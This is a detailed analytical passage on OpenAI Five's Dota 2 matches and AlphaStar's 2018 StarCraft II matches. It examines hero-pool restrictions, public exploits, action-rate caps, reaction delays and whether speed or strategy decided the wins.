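OpenAI Five estimated its chance of winning at 52.8% early in that draft and at 65.1% after OG's first pick, which The Game Haus identifies as Earthshaker. Earthshaker can raise a wall of rock called a fissure, and Berner and colleagues report that the program had trouble with the fissure's geometry and so rated the hero low. PC Gamer described how a well-timed fissure in the August benchmark blocked one of the program's heroes, which stood there until it died. Earthshaker was probably worth more in human hands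 than OpenAI Five estimated, so the jump may overstate how much the pick hurt OG.

OG's Jesse "JerAx" Vainikka made a similar point in LiquidDota's *Jerax Interviewed after playing OpenAI*. He thought the program's predictions during the game described how it would do against itself, and that OG's real chances were significantly higher. The first game was fairly even for a while, and The Register reported that OG led by 19 kills to 16 after 18 minutes. Then OpenAI Five killed three heroes in a row, and it won after 38 minutes. It won the second game in 21 minutes. In a Reddit thread about the match, gwern noted that the program had rated OG's chances higher after the second draft than after the first, but OG still lost much sooner.

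OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement since The International to training with eight times as much computation. The new version won 99.9% of its games against the August version, but it had an advantage because the August version had trained on an earlier release of Dota 2.

### The public games

In April 2019, OpenAI held public games, called Arena, to see whether people could find a reliable way to beat OpenAI Five. Players had found several reliable ways to beat OpenAI's one-on-one bot in 2017.

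OpenAI Five won 7,215 games, 99.4% of the total, but this includes 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, sometimes straight after a bad draft. Berner and colleagues counted these as wins because OpenAI Five never abandons a game. Excluding these games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. Few of the opponents were professionals, and many teams may have been made up of strangers.

The first human win came after 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. ONE Esports names the winners as Alpha Red, a professional Thai team. Of the 3,193 teams, 29 won at least once. Together, those 29 won 24% of their games, so most could not win reliably. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported that three teams won three games in a row and one won ten.

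The team with ten wins used the same plan each time. According to ONE Esports, the players spread out, attacked buildings and avoided group fights with OpenAI Five. They killed OpenAI Five's creeps before the creeps reached the human base. Buildings in Dota take much less damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so OpenAI Five's heroes couldn't damage them much on their own. The players used invisibility to escape or to hit a building and leave, and they bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once they had exposed OpenAI Five's ancient, OpenAI Five was slow to return to defend it.

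PC Gamer had noticed in August that OpenAI Five had trouble with invisibility, and eight months of training did not fix the problem. The program also tended to group up and fight, so in training against itself it probably met few opponents that did not. The winning plan was dependable for a team that could carry it out, but it took coordination, and the players who beat the program had an average rating of 6,500. Brockman's claim that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works on hand-programmed bots is therefore fair.

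### Training with more heroes

OpenAI began with heroes it expected to be easy to learn, mostly ones that attack from a distance and have simple abilities, and later added others for balance. After The International, it tried to expand the pool to 25. nadipity says that the first two additions, Drow Ranger and Huskar, came close to the level of the original heroes. Pugna, Pudge, Venomancer, Mirana and Windranger followed. After several weeks, OpenAI estimated that its system played the new heroes at about the 95th percentile of players, which was too low for a match against professionals, so it dropped them. It also removed Lich, whose abilities had changed in an update, leaving 17 heroes.

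Berner and colleagues tested larger pools in a separate experiment. They trained small versions of the program with pools of different sizes, up to 80 heroes, and compared how quickly each reached a given skill rating. They measured this as

speedup = (training steps the 17-hero version needed) / (training steps the other version needed)

With 80 heroes, the speedup was about 0.8. Berner and colleagues describe this as training 20% slower and suggest that a full-scale program could reach a similar level with about 20% more training. Their formula gives 1/0.8 = 1.25, or 25% more training, but either increase is small for nearly five times as many heroes.

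The experiment supports less optimism than that. To compare the versions fairly, Berner and colleagues tested all of them in games with the same five heroes. The result therefore shows that learning 80 heroes does little to hold back a program's play with five of them, but not how well the program played the other 75. The runs also covered only about the first week of training, at a much reduced scale, and the pool left out every hero that depends on summons or illusions. Berner and colleagues warn that the slowdown could grow later in training. In the full-scale attempt with 25 heroes, the difficulty was in bringing the newly added heroes up to professional level.

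### Whether the restricted game was still Dota

OpenAI wrote in June 2018 that the restricted hero set "makes the game very different from how Dota is played at world-elite level", where teams draft from more than a hundred heroes. It thought the difference from ordinary public games was smaller. It also described wards and Roshan as central to professional play, and it had restored both by The International. After the courier change, it said it had removed the last major restriction separating its matches from what most professionals consider "Real Dota", although the hero pool was still limited to 18.

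Some players thought OG had lost at a different game from standard Dota 2. In the Reddit thread with OpenAI's developers, one of them calculated that 17 heroes make 6,188 possible teams of five, while the full roster of 117 makes 167,549,733. He concluded that OpenAI Five had mastered 0.0037% of Dota's line-ups, and compared this to a chess computer learning one line of one opening and declaring victory. A commenter in gwern's thread added that professionals had no reason to practise the 17-hero game because no tournament used it. Another argued that the pool lacked the fast-moving heroes needed for split-pushing, the usual answer to early attacks like OpenAI Five's.

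The count of line-ups exaggerates the gap. Neither a network nor a person learns each team of five from scratch, and the 80-hero experiment suggests that much of what a network learns carries over. The missing heroes are a better objection, but the team that won ten games in Arena split-pushed successfully with the heroes available. JerAx said that OG should have done the same. He explained that OG would have split up and taken the map against a stronger human team, but was too confident that it could outplay the program in fights.

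Lack of practice is harder to rule out as a reason for OG's loss. OpenAI had announced weeks earlier that the rules would resemble those of The International, so OG could have prepared for the small hero pool, but not much for OpenAI Five itself, which few people had played. OG's captain, Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, expected that in a longer series his team would win at least one of five games and win very reliably after fifty. Team Secret's recovery in August 2018 and the ten-win streak in Arena make his prediction believable. But OG did worse in its second game than in its first, and Team Lithium, SG e-sports and Alliance each played three or four games and lost them all.

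Dota's core arguably survived the restrictions, because both sides still had to gather gold, place wards, decide when to fight Roshan, move heroes around the map and judge whether to attack or retreat. OpenAI Five beat professionals at this even when both teams had identical heroes. Its play also taught professionals something about the full game. JerAx said it had convinced him that human teams give too much gold to one or two star heroes and too little to the others.

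The OG match is therefore good evidence that OpenAI Five, given its speed and its access to data, could play out a game of Dota at the level of the best teams. It provides little evidence about whether the program could choose heroes from the full roster or handle a hero it had rarely met. Irpan regretted the limited hero pool most, because he had hoped that an AI would find strategies among the heroes that professionals overlook. He also noted that the drafting method, which depended on listing every match-up, would not work with the full roster.

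OpenAI's David Farhi said in the Reddit session that there was not much more to gain from competition after beating OG with 17 heroes, and the company ended the competitive part of the project without trying the remaining heroes. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a later paper on games like Dota, treats the limited hero pool as OpenAI Five's major restriction and expanding the pool as the problem still to solve.

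## AlphaStar's action limit in the December 2018 matches

DeepMind set an explicit limit on how many actions AlphaStar could take. It did not remove units or abilities from StarCraft II, whereas OpenAI had removed heroes and items from Dota 2. The action limit was loose over short periods, and much of the dispute about the December 2018 matches concerns what AlphaStar could do in a few seconds of combat.

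### The conditions of the ten games

In AlphaStar's 5–0 wins over TLO and MaNa, both sides always played the Protoss race. All ten games took place on one map, Catalyst, in version 4.6.2 of the game, which was older than the version professionals were using by then. DeepMind trained AlphaStar for a single race to save time and make internal results less variable.

Having to play Protoss mattered more for TLO, a Zerg specialist, although he was good enough with Protoss to reach Grandmaster. DeepMind described MaNa as one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world. MaNa also faced better opponents, because DeepMind had trained AlphaStar for another week. Korzekwa compiled the results of the training games and found that the versions MaNa faced had won 94% of their games against the versions TLO faced.

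DeepMind announced that the matches were played "under professional match conditions" and "without any game restrictions". In The Escapist's *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II*, the game developer Shamus Young objected to the second phrase. He compared TLO's defeat to beating the basketball player Michael Jordan at hockey. He also noted that StarCraft II normally picks one of seven maps at random. Some are small and lead to early fights, while others have room for long games between large armies. Human players therefore develop methods that work on all seven, but AlphaStar could specialise in one map, Catalyst.

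AlphaStar had some ability to play on other maps. Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, said his team once left the map setting on an internal leaderboard blank by mistake, so AlphaStar played on every map in the online pool. It was still strong, though not as strong as in the matches.

AlphaStar was also a different opponent in each game. Its training league contained hundreds of separately trained versions, called agents, and DeepMind picked five for each match without using any twice. DeepMind drew them from the league's Nash distribution, the mixture of agents that is hardest to exploit. The agents played differently, partly because DeepMind gave some of them extra rewards. One received 2 points instead of 1 for a win in which it had built at least one disruptor, a Protoss unit.

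David Silver, another of the project's leaders, suggested thinking of the league as one player with many strategies. Human professionals also change their plans between games, but they usually keep many of the same habits, and a five-game match gives the opponent time to find them. Young noted that the human players often spotted a weakness too late to use it and then never met that agent again. TLO said afterwards that he hadn't known even roughly how strong his opponent would be.

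In all ten games AlphaStar also had its whole-map view, with no camera to move.

### Four budgets

DeepMind's announcement gave AlphaStar's average speed but did not mention a cap. Vinyals described the cap the next day, when members of the public questioned him about the high speeds they had seen. It set a maximum rate over each of four periods, and DeepMind discarded any actions above it. Each rate can be converted into a number of actions:

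actions allowed = maximum APM × length of period in seconds / 60

| Period | Maximum rate | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 APM | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 APM | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 APM | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 APM | 300 |

The cap did not require AlphaStar to spread its actions evenly. It could take 50 actions in one second and then do nothing for four. During that second its speed would be 50 × 60 = 3,000 APM, but its average over the five seconds would be 600 APM, within the cap.

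The limits over longer periods restricted how often AlphaStar could do this, but only loosely. For example, it could take 50 actions in each of six one-second bursts, starting 0, 5, 15, 30, 35 and 45 seconds into a minute, and stay within all four limits. It would be idle for the other 54 seconds, and its average for the minute would be 300 APM, an ordinary speed for a professional.

AlphaStar was too slow to use the cap to this extent. Its neural network took about 50 milliseconds (ms) to compute an action, which allows around 20 actions a second, or 1,200 APM. At that speed it would use all the actions allowed in five seconds within two and a half seconds, which is still long enough to change the result of a battle.

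Vinyals did not specify whether the periods were rolling or fixed blocks. With fixed blocks, AlphaStar could have taken 50 actions at the end of one five-second block and 50 more at the start of the next, making 100 actions with hardly a pause between them.

### Why the game's counter showed more than 600

Viewers noticed the on-screen APM counter rise far above 600. *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a discussion of an analysis by Aleksi Pietikäinen, reports peaks of over 1,000 APM for five seconds and over 1,500 for fractions of a second. DeepMind counted actions differently from the game, which is why these peaks appeared to violate the cap.

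StarCraft II counts an order with a target, such as attacking a particular place, as two actions. It counts an order without a target, such as stop, as one action, selecting units as one, and moving the camera as zero. AlphaStar could select units and send them to attack a target in a single agent action, which the game could count as three actions, one for the selection and two for the attack.

The limit of 50 agent actions in five seconds could therefore appear on the counter as 150 actions, or 1,800 APM. A reading of 1,000 APM over five seconds is about 83 counted actions. If each agent action counted as two or three, AlphaStar took between 28 and 42 agent actions, which is within the limit. So the high readings are not evidence that DeepMind failed to enforce the limit.

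Vinyals said that DeepMind consulted TLO and Blizzard and took the cap's values from human statistics. Published APM figures for humans usually come from the game's counter or similar software. If DeepMind took 600 APM from such figures and applied it to agent actions, it let AlphaStar act at up to three times the human rate. It may have avoided this by first converting human play into agent actions, which it had to do anyway for AlphaStar to learn from replays. Vinyals did not say which it did.

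### What people do at 600 APM

Even when actions are counted the same way, a human's 50 actions in five seconds are usually much less useful than a program's could be. Korzekwa looked at the commands behind some of the highest peaks in human action rates. In the second game against AlphaStar, MaNa was fastest near the beginning, when he had little to do. He was switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving either new orders. Korzekwa guessed that MaNa might have been warming up his fingers.

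Korzekwa's other example is Serral, one of the best players in the world, who reached 600 APM for ten seconds while managing his base after two battles. About a third of the 100 actions he made in that time came from repeating the commands that turn Zerg larvae into soldiers. Each repeat was useful because it produced a unit, but Serral could issue a whole series by holding down a key for a few hundred milliseconds. With altered computer settings, a held key can repeat more than 100 times a second, or 6,000 APM.

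A cap based on these human peaks allows for repeated actions and empty switching, but the program doesn't have to use its actions that way. AlphaStar could give 50 different orders to 50 different units, each with an exact target. In Korzekwa's replay measurements, AlphaStar acted fastest in combat, where such orders are most valuable.

Vinyals pointed out that AlphaStar wasted actions too. It had learned from human replays to repeat move commands and give its workers unnecessary orders, so its effective APM was well below its total. This makes its average APM look more reasonable, but does not show how fast it acted in battles. The cap included useless actions, so AlphaStar could raise its effective APM in a fight by wasting fewer actions, without exceeding the cap.

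### The average delay of 350 milliseconds

DeepMind reported that AlphaStar reacted after 350 ms on average, which is slower than the 250 ms typical of people in simple laboratory tests. Silver explained the figure as the sum of three parts. The waits that AlphaStar chose between looks at the game averaged 250 ms. The network then needed about 50 ms to compute its next action, and communication with the game took another 50 ms:

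250 + 50 + 50 = 350 ms

This sum includes the entire wait, as if every event happened just after AlphaStar had looked. If AlphaStar had looked every 250 ms, events would on average have occurred halfway between looks, giving an average response time of 125 + 50 + 50 = 225 ms. The true average is somewhat longer because the waits were irregular and more events fall within long waits than short ones. Still, the 350 ms figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI Five's 217 ms, which accounts for events occurring at different points in the cycle.

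The bigger problem is that an average over a whole game is a poor measure of reaction time during fights. Suppose AlphaStar waited 272 ms before nine out of ten looks and 50 ms before the tenth. The average wait would still be about 250 ms, but by Silver's method of adding the parts, the fastest tenth of its reactions would take 150 ms. If those all came during battles, AlphaStar would fight with a delay of 150 ms while its published average remained 350 ms.

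These waits are invented for the example, but some of AlphaStar's real delays were short. DeepMind's announcement included a small chart of the delays, and one viewer read the shortest as 67 ms. If that reading is right, the times for computation and communication must have varied as well, because Silver's figures for those two alone add up to 100 ms.

AlphaStar's ability to choose when to look isn't unfair in itself, because people also pay closer attention during a fight. But people cannot respond to a surprise in 67 ms, however closely they watch. An average does not rule out responses that fast, whereas a minimum delay, like the one OpenAI Five had, would have prevented them.

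### Why DeepMind wanted a cap, and why not a lower one

Vinyals did not want AlphaStar to win through speed alone. Pietikäinen quotes him as saying that playing at very high APM "doesn't really help us measure our agents' capabilities and progress" and makes the game useless as a benchmark. When a member of the public asked about an uncapped version, he said DeepMind was "not interested in unlimited APM StarCraft".

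In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Vinyals gave another reason for the limits. He wanted AlphaStar to recognise when it could not control some units perfectly, move them to safety and return to them later. A program that can control everything at once never has to make that decision. He said the limits had made AlphaStar's skills possible.

Vinyals did not want to remove speed from the game altogether, however. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Oriol Vinyals* episode of April 2019, he described speed and accuracy of clicking as an important part of StarCraft skill. He had played the first StarCraft at what he called a "pseudo professional" level in the late 1990s. It was hard to decide how much speed to allow. Young asked whether the limit should match the fastest player or an average professional, and he thought there was no clear answer.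 A program may lose only because a low cap makes it too slow to carry out its plans, and it can win with poor plans if the cap is too high.

Vinyals said that early on DeepMind had trained agents with much lower APM caps, but "they did not micro at all". He did not give the caps or the agents' win rates. This may be because an agent with few actions does better to use them on its economy and production than on controlling individual soldiers.

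Pietikäinen suspected another reason. According to a commenter on *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, he argued that AlphaStar had picked up useless clicking from human replays. Under a tight cap, these clicks would have left it few actions for learning to fight, so DeepMind had to raise the cap, which then allowed inhuman speed in battle.

The same commenter noticed a weakness in this explanation. If AlphaStar's high APM consisted of useless clicks, they did not help it win, and the matches were fairer than they looked. If the clicks were useful, AlphaStar had at least partly overcome the habit of useless clicking. The explanation works best if AlphaStar needed the high cap early in training, then learned to use its actions well, and DeepMind never lowered the cap afterward. Vinyals's remark about the early agents fits this account but is much too brief to confirm it. DeepMind could also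 have dealt with useless clicks directly, by removing them from the replays or by giving AlphaStar a small penalty for each action.

One member of the public suggested that Vinyals train an agent limited to about 100 APM in the same league as the faster agents. Such an agent could not have won battles through superior unit control, so it would have needed other ways to win. Vinyals called training with low APM "quite interesting" but did not promise to try it. Later that year, DeepMind lowered the cap to 22 actions in five seconds for AlphaStar's online games.

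### DeepMind's chart and its correction

DeepMind charted how often AlphaStar and the professionals MaNa and TLO reached different levels of actions per minute (APM). AlphaStar averaged 277 APM, MaNa 390 and TLO 678. DeepMind described AlphaStar's average as "significantly lower" than the professionals' but added that AlphaStar's actions might be more precise.

TLO's average is implausible as a measure of his speed, because it is above the 600 APM that, according to Korzekwa, a very fast player reaches only in short bursts. On 29 January, five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a clarification under the chart explaining that TLO used rapid-fire hotkeys, which repeat a command while held down. He also used key combinations that remove units from one control group (a set of units saved to a key) and add them to another. Both raised his count far above the number of separate decisions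 he made. The clarification also noted that AlphaStar's bursts of effective APM were "sometimes higher than both players".

Even without TLO, the chart's basic comparison holds, because AlphaStar's average APM was 29% below MaNa's. But critics were worried about short bursts of useful actions, and DeepMind conceded that AlphaStar was sometimes faster than both humans in those bursts. This concession matters more than the explanation of TLO's average. A commenter on *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) had wanted this information, asking for effective APM instead of "worthless apms".

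Some people thought DeepMind had misled the public on purpose. One commenter on *Did AlphaStar just click faster* considered the chart strong evidence of "malicious misrepresentation or willful ignorance" by at least part of the team. The chart was misleading to anyone who did not know how professionals inflate their APM, and people who knew StarCraft as well as Vinyals should have noticed. Intent is harder to establish, since DeepMind openly stated that AlphaStar had played one race on one map with a view of the whole map, and it had consulted TLO and Blizzard about speed. Vinyals admitted that his team had asked only a few people and said it would take the public's criticism into account.

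After the clarification, DeepMind's announcement still attributed the wins to "superior macro and micro-strategic decision-making, rather than superior click-rate", faster reactions or the raw interface. As evidence, DeepMind cited the average APM, the average delay and a comparison between two new agents, one that saw the whole map and one that used a camera. The camera agent became almost as strong as the other in DeepMind's internal ratings.

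In that comparison, DeepMind tested only the effect of the camera, so it doesn't show how click rate affected the results. DeepMind published no comparison of agents with different caps in January 2019, although it had already trained some agents with very low APM.

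## Whether speed or strategy decided AlphaStar's wins

On the January broadcast, DeepMind's David Silver pointed out that AlphaStar used fewer actions than a professional. GamesBeat's *DeepMind’s AlphaStar AI sweeps StarCraft II pros in head-to-head match* quotes his conclusion that it was winning "by not clicking insanely but by doing something much smarter than that". Many StarCraft players watched the same games and concluded the opposite. Their argument rests on three claims:

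- In combat, AlphaStar acted faster than any human can.
- Those bursts of speed decided the games.
- Without them, AlphaStar would have lost.

The replays support the claim about combat speed fairly well. It is harder to show that speed decided the games, and harder still to show that a slower AlphaStar would have lost, because no slower version played TLO or MaNa in December.

### The Stalker battle

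The clearest example of AlphaStar's speed comes from its fourth game against MaNa. AlphaStar had built an army mostly of Stalkers, ranged Protoss units available early in the game. An upgrade called Blink lets a Stalker instantly jump a short distance. MaNa had built Immortals, heavy walkers that do extra damage to armoured units such as Stalkers. A handful of Immortals firing together can destroy a Stalker almost at once, so between human players a large force of Immortals normally beats a large force of Stalkers.

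Irpan (2019) describes how AlphaStar controlled three groups of Stalkers at once, each darting in to shoot at MaNa's army and then pulling back. The Stalkers wore down MaNa's Immortals until none were left, and that won AlphaStar the game. The fighting spread over about three screens, and the game's counter reached 1,500 APM.

Blink is so valuable because a badly damaged Stalker shoots as hard as a healthy one. Suppose that ten Stalkers are fighting and the enemy can kill one every two seconds (the numbers are invented). If every Stalker stays in place until it dies, ten of them shoot for the first two seconds, nine for the next two, and so on. Added together, the Stalkers spend this long shooting:

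2 × (10 + 9 + 8 + ... + 1) = 110 seconds

If each Stalker instead jumps back just before it would die, the enemy has to start on a fresh one. The enemy still needs 20 seconds to wear down the whole group, but all ten Stalkers survive until the end. Apart from the moments they spend out of range, they shoot for 10 × 20 = 200 seconds, so perfect timing nearly doubles the damage they do.

Human professionals use Blink in the same way, but they have to spot each damaged Stalker in a crowd, select it without its neighbours, and aim the jump. To match AlphaStar, MaNa would have had to do this in three places at once.

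Irpan wrote that AlphaStar sometimes seemed to build Stalkers "in pure defiance of common sense". A viewer in the forum thread *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* estimated that AlphaStar's control made its armies fight as if they were 10 to 20% larger. Another thought DeepMind might as well have given the program bonus minerals. That comparison is a good one for the Stalker battle, because MaNa could scout the number of Stalkers and build the right units to beat them, but he could not tell from scouting how much stronger AlphaStar's control would make the Stalkers.

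This battle was unusual, though. One commenter found that in most of AlphaStar's other fights, which involved six to ten units, it acted at about the same rate as the human. The commenter thought its advantage in those fights came from better clicks rather than faster clicking.

### How fast people fight

Aleksi Pietikäinen, whose essay reported AlphaStar's bursts above 1,000 APM, thought AlphaStar was winning "specifically because it is demonstrating superhuman execution". According to Boing Boing, he also argued that DeepMind's cap failed to hold AlphaStar to what a human can physically do, and that DeepMind most likely knew this. Boing Boing suspected that DeepMind had made an honest mistake, misled by AlphaStar's low average speed.

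In a comment on Shamus Young's website, a reader summarised Pietikäinen's comparison of AlphaStar with Serral, whom Pietikäinen considered 50% faster than any other player in the world. AlphaStar's average rate of effective actions was similar to Serral's, but in battle it could act two or three times as fast. It could therefore win even when it attacked uphill through a narrow passage with a badly chosen army.

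Pietikäinen theorizes that useless clicking forced DeepMind to loosen the cap. Whatever DeepMind's reason, if AlphaStar trained with fast bursts available, it would have settled on plans that work only with such bursts. Speed would then have shaped its strategy as well as its fighting.

The essay's estimate of human speed is less convincing. One summary gives its limit for the fastest player as 500 APM for a second or two. Korzekwa found that professionals often reach 550 to 600 APM over five seconds, but usually when they are not fighting. Korzekwa therefore had to separate combat from the rest of the game to compare AlphaStar with humans.

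In the second game against MaNa, MaNa was faster than AlphaStar both on average (270 APM to 180) and in his fastest five seconds (615 APM to 495). But his peak came from switching between units to no effect early in the game, while AlphaStar's came near the end, in the battle that probably won it the game. In those seconds, AlphaStar moved its army into MaNa's base while keeping the units together and away from dangerous spots. It shot the most vulnerable defenders first, lifted others off the ground to disable them, and sent units after MaNa's workers once most of his army was gone. It also gave a few orders back at its own base.

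Korzekwa then looked for the fastest human play in combat. He asked StarCraft fans on Reddit to name exceptionally fast professionals and found 51 tournament replays with at least one of them. He analysed 15, leaving out files that no longer opened and many that repeated a player, map or pairing of races. He used a program called Scelight to measure each player's APM in five-second blocks. He noted each player's three highest peaks, watched the replay to see whether they came during combat, and added two to four more blocks from combat. He also took about ten measurements from each of MaNa's five games against AlphaStar.

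The table gives his main results. The right-hand column converts each rate into a number of actions, which is APM × 5 / 60.

| | APM over five seconds | Actions in five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Human peaks outside combat | Often 550–600 | 46–50 |
| Human peaks in combat | Mostly 200–350 | 17–29 |
| Most that Korzekwa could confidently credit to a human in combat | 400–450 | 33–38 |
| Lowest combat peak he found for a human winner | 215 | 18 |
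| AlphaStar's lowest peak in a win over MaNa | Just under 500 | About 41 |

Korzekwa found 14 cases in which AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat, and six in which it stayed above 500 APM for more than five seconds. It did so without missing a target or wasting actions on repeated clicks. He concluded that its speed advantage over MaNa was large enough to have "substantially influenced the match". He thought AlphaStar probably won through speed, but that this was harder to prove than many of DeepMind's critics believed.

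He listed several possible errors. He is not a StarCraft expert, and he judged by eye whether a player was mainly fighting. A few Reddit users and friends had chosen the fast players for him. Scelight seemed to misplace events by a few seconds, which matters when the blocks are only five seconds long. That length was somewhat arbitrary. The program also left out camera movements and perhaps other actions he did not know about.

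Most of these errors would not create the gap he found. Choosing fast players should have raised the human figures. His difficulty in separating combat from other activity should have raised them too, because the fastest human "combat" blocks tended to include repeated clicks and orders for new units. Five-second blocks also hide the very short bursts in which viewers saw AlphaStar's highest speeds. The misplaced events are a more serious problem, because they could have moved some human combat actions into the wrong block. But the error would have to be large and one-sided to explain why AlphaStar reached nearly 500 APM in every win over MaNa while human players mostly stayed below 350.

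The comparison is also complicated because the game can count one of AlphaStar's commands as several actions. But a human needs separate inputs to select units and send them to attack, so the recorded totals still give a reasonable idea of how much each side got done.

Korzekwa did not measure the five games against TLO, so his results cover only half of AlphaStar's December wins. In the games he measured, AlphaStar almost certainly fought faster than people do.

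### Precision and divided attention

AlphaStar would have had an advantage even at MaNa's speed, because its actions were more accurate. A machine learning researcher who questioned DeepMind after the broadcast compared this to playing the piano. For a person, hitting one key 1,000 times is much easier than playing a random series of 1,000 notes, but a program can do both equally well. Both also add the same number of actions to an APM count.

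People lose accuracy when they hurry. Another viewer thought MaNa could have ordered ten groups of Stalkers to jump as quickly as AlphaStar did, but could never have picked those groups out of a large crowd so exactly. Some viewers wanted DeepMind to add errors to AlphaStar's clicks. One suggested making the error larger for faster clicks, so that a click 100 milliseconds after the last one would land somewhere within a wide area, while a click after ten seconds would be perfectly accurate. A lower action limit would not have this effect, because the remaining actions would be as exact as before.

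The Stalker battle also depended on attending to several places at once. A viewer who described himself as a fairly good player thought AlphaStar hadn't been inhumanly fast, but had outmanoeuvred MaNa "by being everywhere at the same time". AlphaStar's view of the whole map made this much easier. A human fighting with three groups in different places has to keep moving the camera between them, and while he commands one group, the other two go without orders.

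AlphaStar was weak at some tasks that take divided attention. TLO said its agents had more trouble with multitasking than he expected, and would often pull back much of their army to deal with a small raid. Another viewer thought AlphaStar sometimes looked like an excellent player with a slow connection, because it failed to save units it had plenty of time to move. Its control was most impressive when it was attacking.

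### What decided the other games

The day after the announcement, a member of the public asked whether AlphaStar had won through decisions or mechanics (how quickly and accurately a player carries out a plan). MaNa answered that unit control was clearly AlphaStar's best quality and that it had won every game in which the two sides had similar numbers of units. He said there had been few crucial decisions, "so I would say its mechanics were the reason for victory". He thought its worst quality was its stubborn reliance on basic units when it could have developed more advanced ones.

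Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019) describes a moment that fits this account. MaNa and AlphaStar had almost equal resources and three Stalkers each. The commentator Dan "Artosis" Stemkoski said that whoever controlled their Stalkers better would take the advantage, and AlphaStar took it.

MaNa's opinion deserves considerable weight because he played the games and knows how a strong human would have fought those battles. But in the same session he said that AlphaStar's biggest advantage was his lack of information about it. When he saw that it had many buildings for producing basic troops and little sign of advanced technology, he expected an attack that would end the game within a minute. A human who builds that way has usually staked everything on the attack, whereas AlphaStar always kept a working economy behind it. As a result, MaNa spent too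 much on defence and neglected his own economy. Good unit control made AlphaStar's attacks more dangerous, but this mistake came from misreading its plan, and he could have learned to avoid it with practice.

TLO's losses are even easier to explain without speed. He told Artosis that he had made many mistakes because he was not a Protoss player. He had prepared by playing about a hundred games as Protoss and rated himself "not pro level", though still among the top percentile of players. AlphaStar also didn't use the standard openings that most of his practice opponents had used.

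Some of AlphaStar's strengths had little to do with fast fighting. Synced reports that it gathered resources at a higher rate than the humans. In the fifth game against MaNa, it put a building in his base early on. While he attacked that building, AlphaStar set up production nearby for an early assault. A viewer who studied the replay thought the first building was a deliberate distraction, though the replay cannot confirm that. Hiding production near the enemy is still a strategic choice, and it seems to have surprised MaNa.

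AlphaStar's habit of building extra workers is better evidence of strategy, because it doesn't require superhuman speed and MaNa copied it. Human players usually stop before a base has all the workers it can use, since each additional one brings in less. AlphaStar kept building them even when this delayed its second base. Irpan explains that the extra workers are useful if the enemy kills some. MaNa tried the idea in his January game against AlphaStar and said it had worked well, though he had not yet tested it against very good Protoss players. He hoped it would be the first thing he had learned from AlphaStar.

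Both players praised AlphaStar more generally. Synced quotes MaNa as saying after his defeat that everything it did was "proper" and "calculated". In DeepMind's announcement, he said it had shown him how much his own play relied on forcing human opponents into mistakes, and TLO said it had used strategies he hadn't thought of. DeepMind had reason to choose flattering quotations, but MaNa was just as complimentary elsewhere. He could admire AlphaStar's plans and still think its unit control had beaten him.

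Other decisions looked poor. The match report *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* mentions attacks on defended high ground and an army that damaged itself because it had so many disruptors, units that fire slow explosive shots. TLO noticed that AlphaStar took too little care around ramps and narrow passages, where an army can't spread out. If AlphaStar won despite bad decisions, its control of its units must have made up for them.

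But a bad decision for a human may be a reasonable one for AlphaStar. A ramp is dangerous partly because a player may misjudge the distance to the enemy or retreat too late. AlphaStar received the exact position of every visible unit and could pull back precisely, so its risk was smaller. Building Stalkers against Immortals also makes sense for a program that can control Stalkers as AlphaStar did. Because AlphaStar had learned a strategy that suited its speed, it is very hard to credit each win to either speed or strategy.

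Korzekwa also surveyed friends, colleagues and members of an effective altruism group on Facebook in early 2019. All 20 people whose answers he could use thought AlphaStar's control in combat had been an important factor. They also rated 12 possible reasons for its wins over MaNa, putting its peak APM and its control of the camera at the top and the choice of map and of human player last. The survey is better evidence of how people saw the matches than of what decided them, because the respondents rated their own knowledge of StarCraft II at 4.6 out of 10 on average and the online argument was already under way when they answered.

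### Whether speed is part of the skill

Bots much faster than AlphaStar had come nowhere near professional level, which gave its defenders a good reply to the claim that it had merely clicked faster. "APM is nothing without a strategy behind it," Irpan wrote. He added that unit control itself consists of rapid decisions. A player has to compare the units on each side and their positions, guess where the rest of the enemy army is, and decide whether to fight or withdraw. Irpan was more impressed by AlphaStar's sense of when to advance and retreat than bothered by its speed, although he could see such battles "getting old" if MaNa had no chance in them.

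Those bots' failure proves that speed alone was not enough to beat a professional, but it doesn't prove that AlphaStar could have won without it. DeepMind would have needed to show a program with AlphaStar's judgement playing at human speed to settle that.

In reply to Korzekwa's study, a former semi-professional who had been a Grandmaster and earned money as a coach argued that the whole debate about APM was misguided, because the skill in StarCraft is working out the right actions very quickly. A beginner may need several seconds to decide on a move that a professional knows at once from years of practising similar situations. He said MaNa's rapid switching between groups proved that human hands can move faster than they normally do in battle, and that people fight more slowly because they can't think of the right orders any faster. On this view, AlphaStar beat MaNa in the same way that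 MaNa would beat an amateur. He compared it to speed chess, where a strong program beats a person by finding better moves in the time available, not by moving the pieces faster.

MaNa's 615 APM is weak evidence of how fast he could control units in a fight, because he reached it by pressing keys he knew by heart, without aiming at anything. Picking single Stalkers out of a moving crowd takes accurate mouse movements, which are slower. Korzekwa found that people act less often in combat, but this could be because they have more to think about or because they have more to aim at. The former semi-professional predicted that a program with a mouse and humanlike hands would still make most of AlphaStar's "inhuman" plays, but nobody had built one to test this.

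He also accepted that the matches were unfair. He said researchers who wanted to test long-term planning should have picked a game like Frozen Synapse, which he thought a player could win only by planning well. Another commenter suggested slowing StarCraft to a tenth of its normal speed. Humans would then have time to choose and carry out each order carefully, as in slow chess, and AlphaStar would have to rely more on its plans.

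However, time pressure also tests planning, because players can't do everything and have to choose what to neglect. Irpan quotes Sean "Day[9]" Plott, a well-known StarCraft commentator, who said that even professionals constantly forget things during a game because "it's hard to be a commander". A human player's skill includes deciding how to use limited speed, as well as speed itself. During the Stalker battle, AlphaStar was fast enough to avoid many of those decisions.

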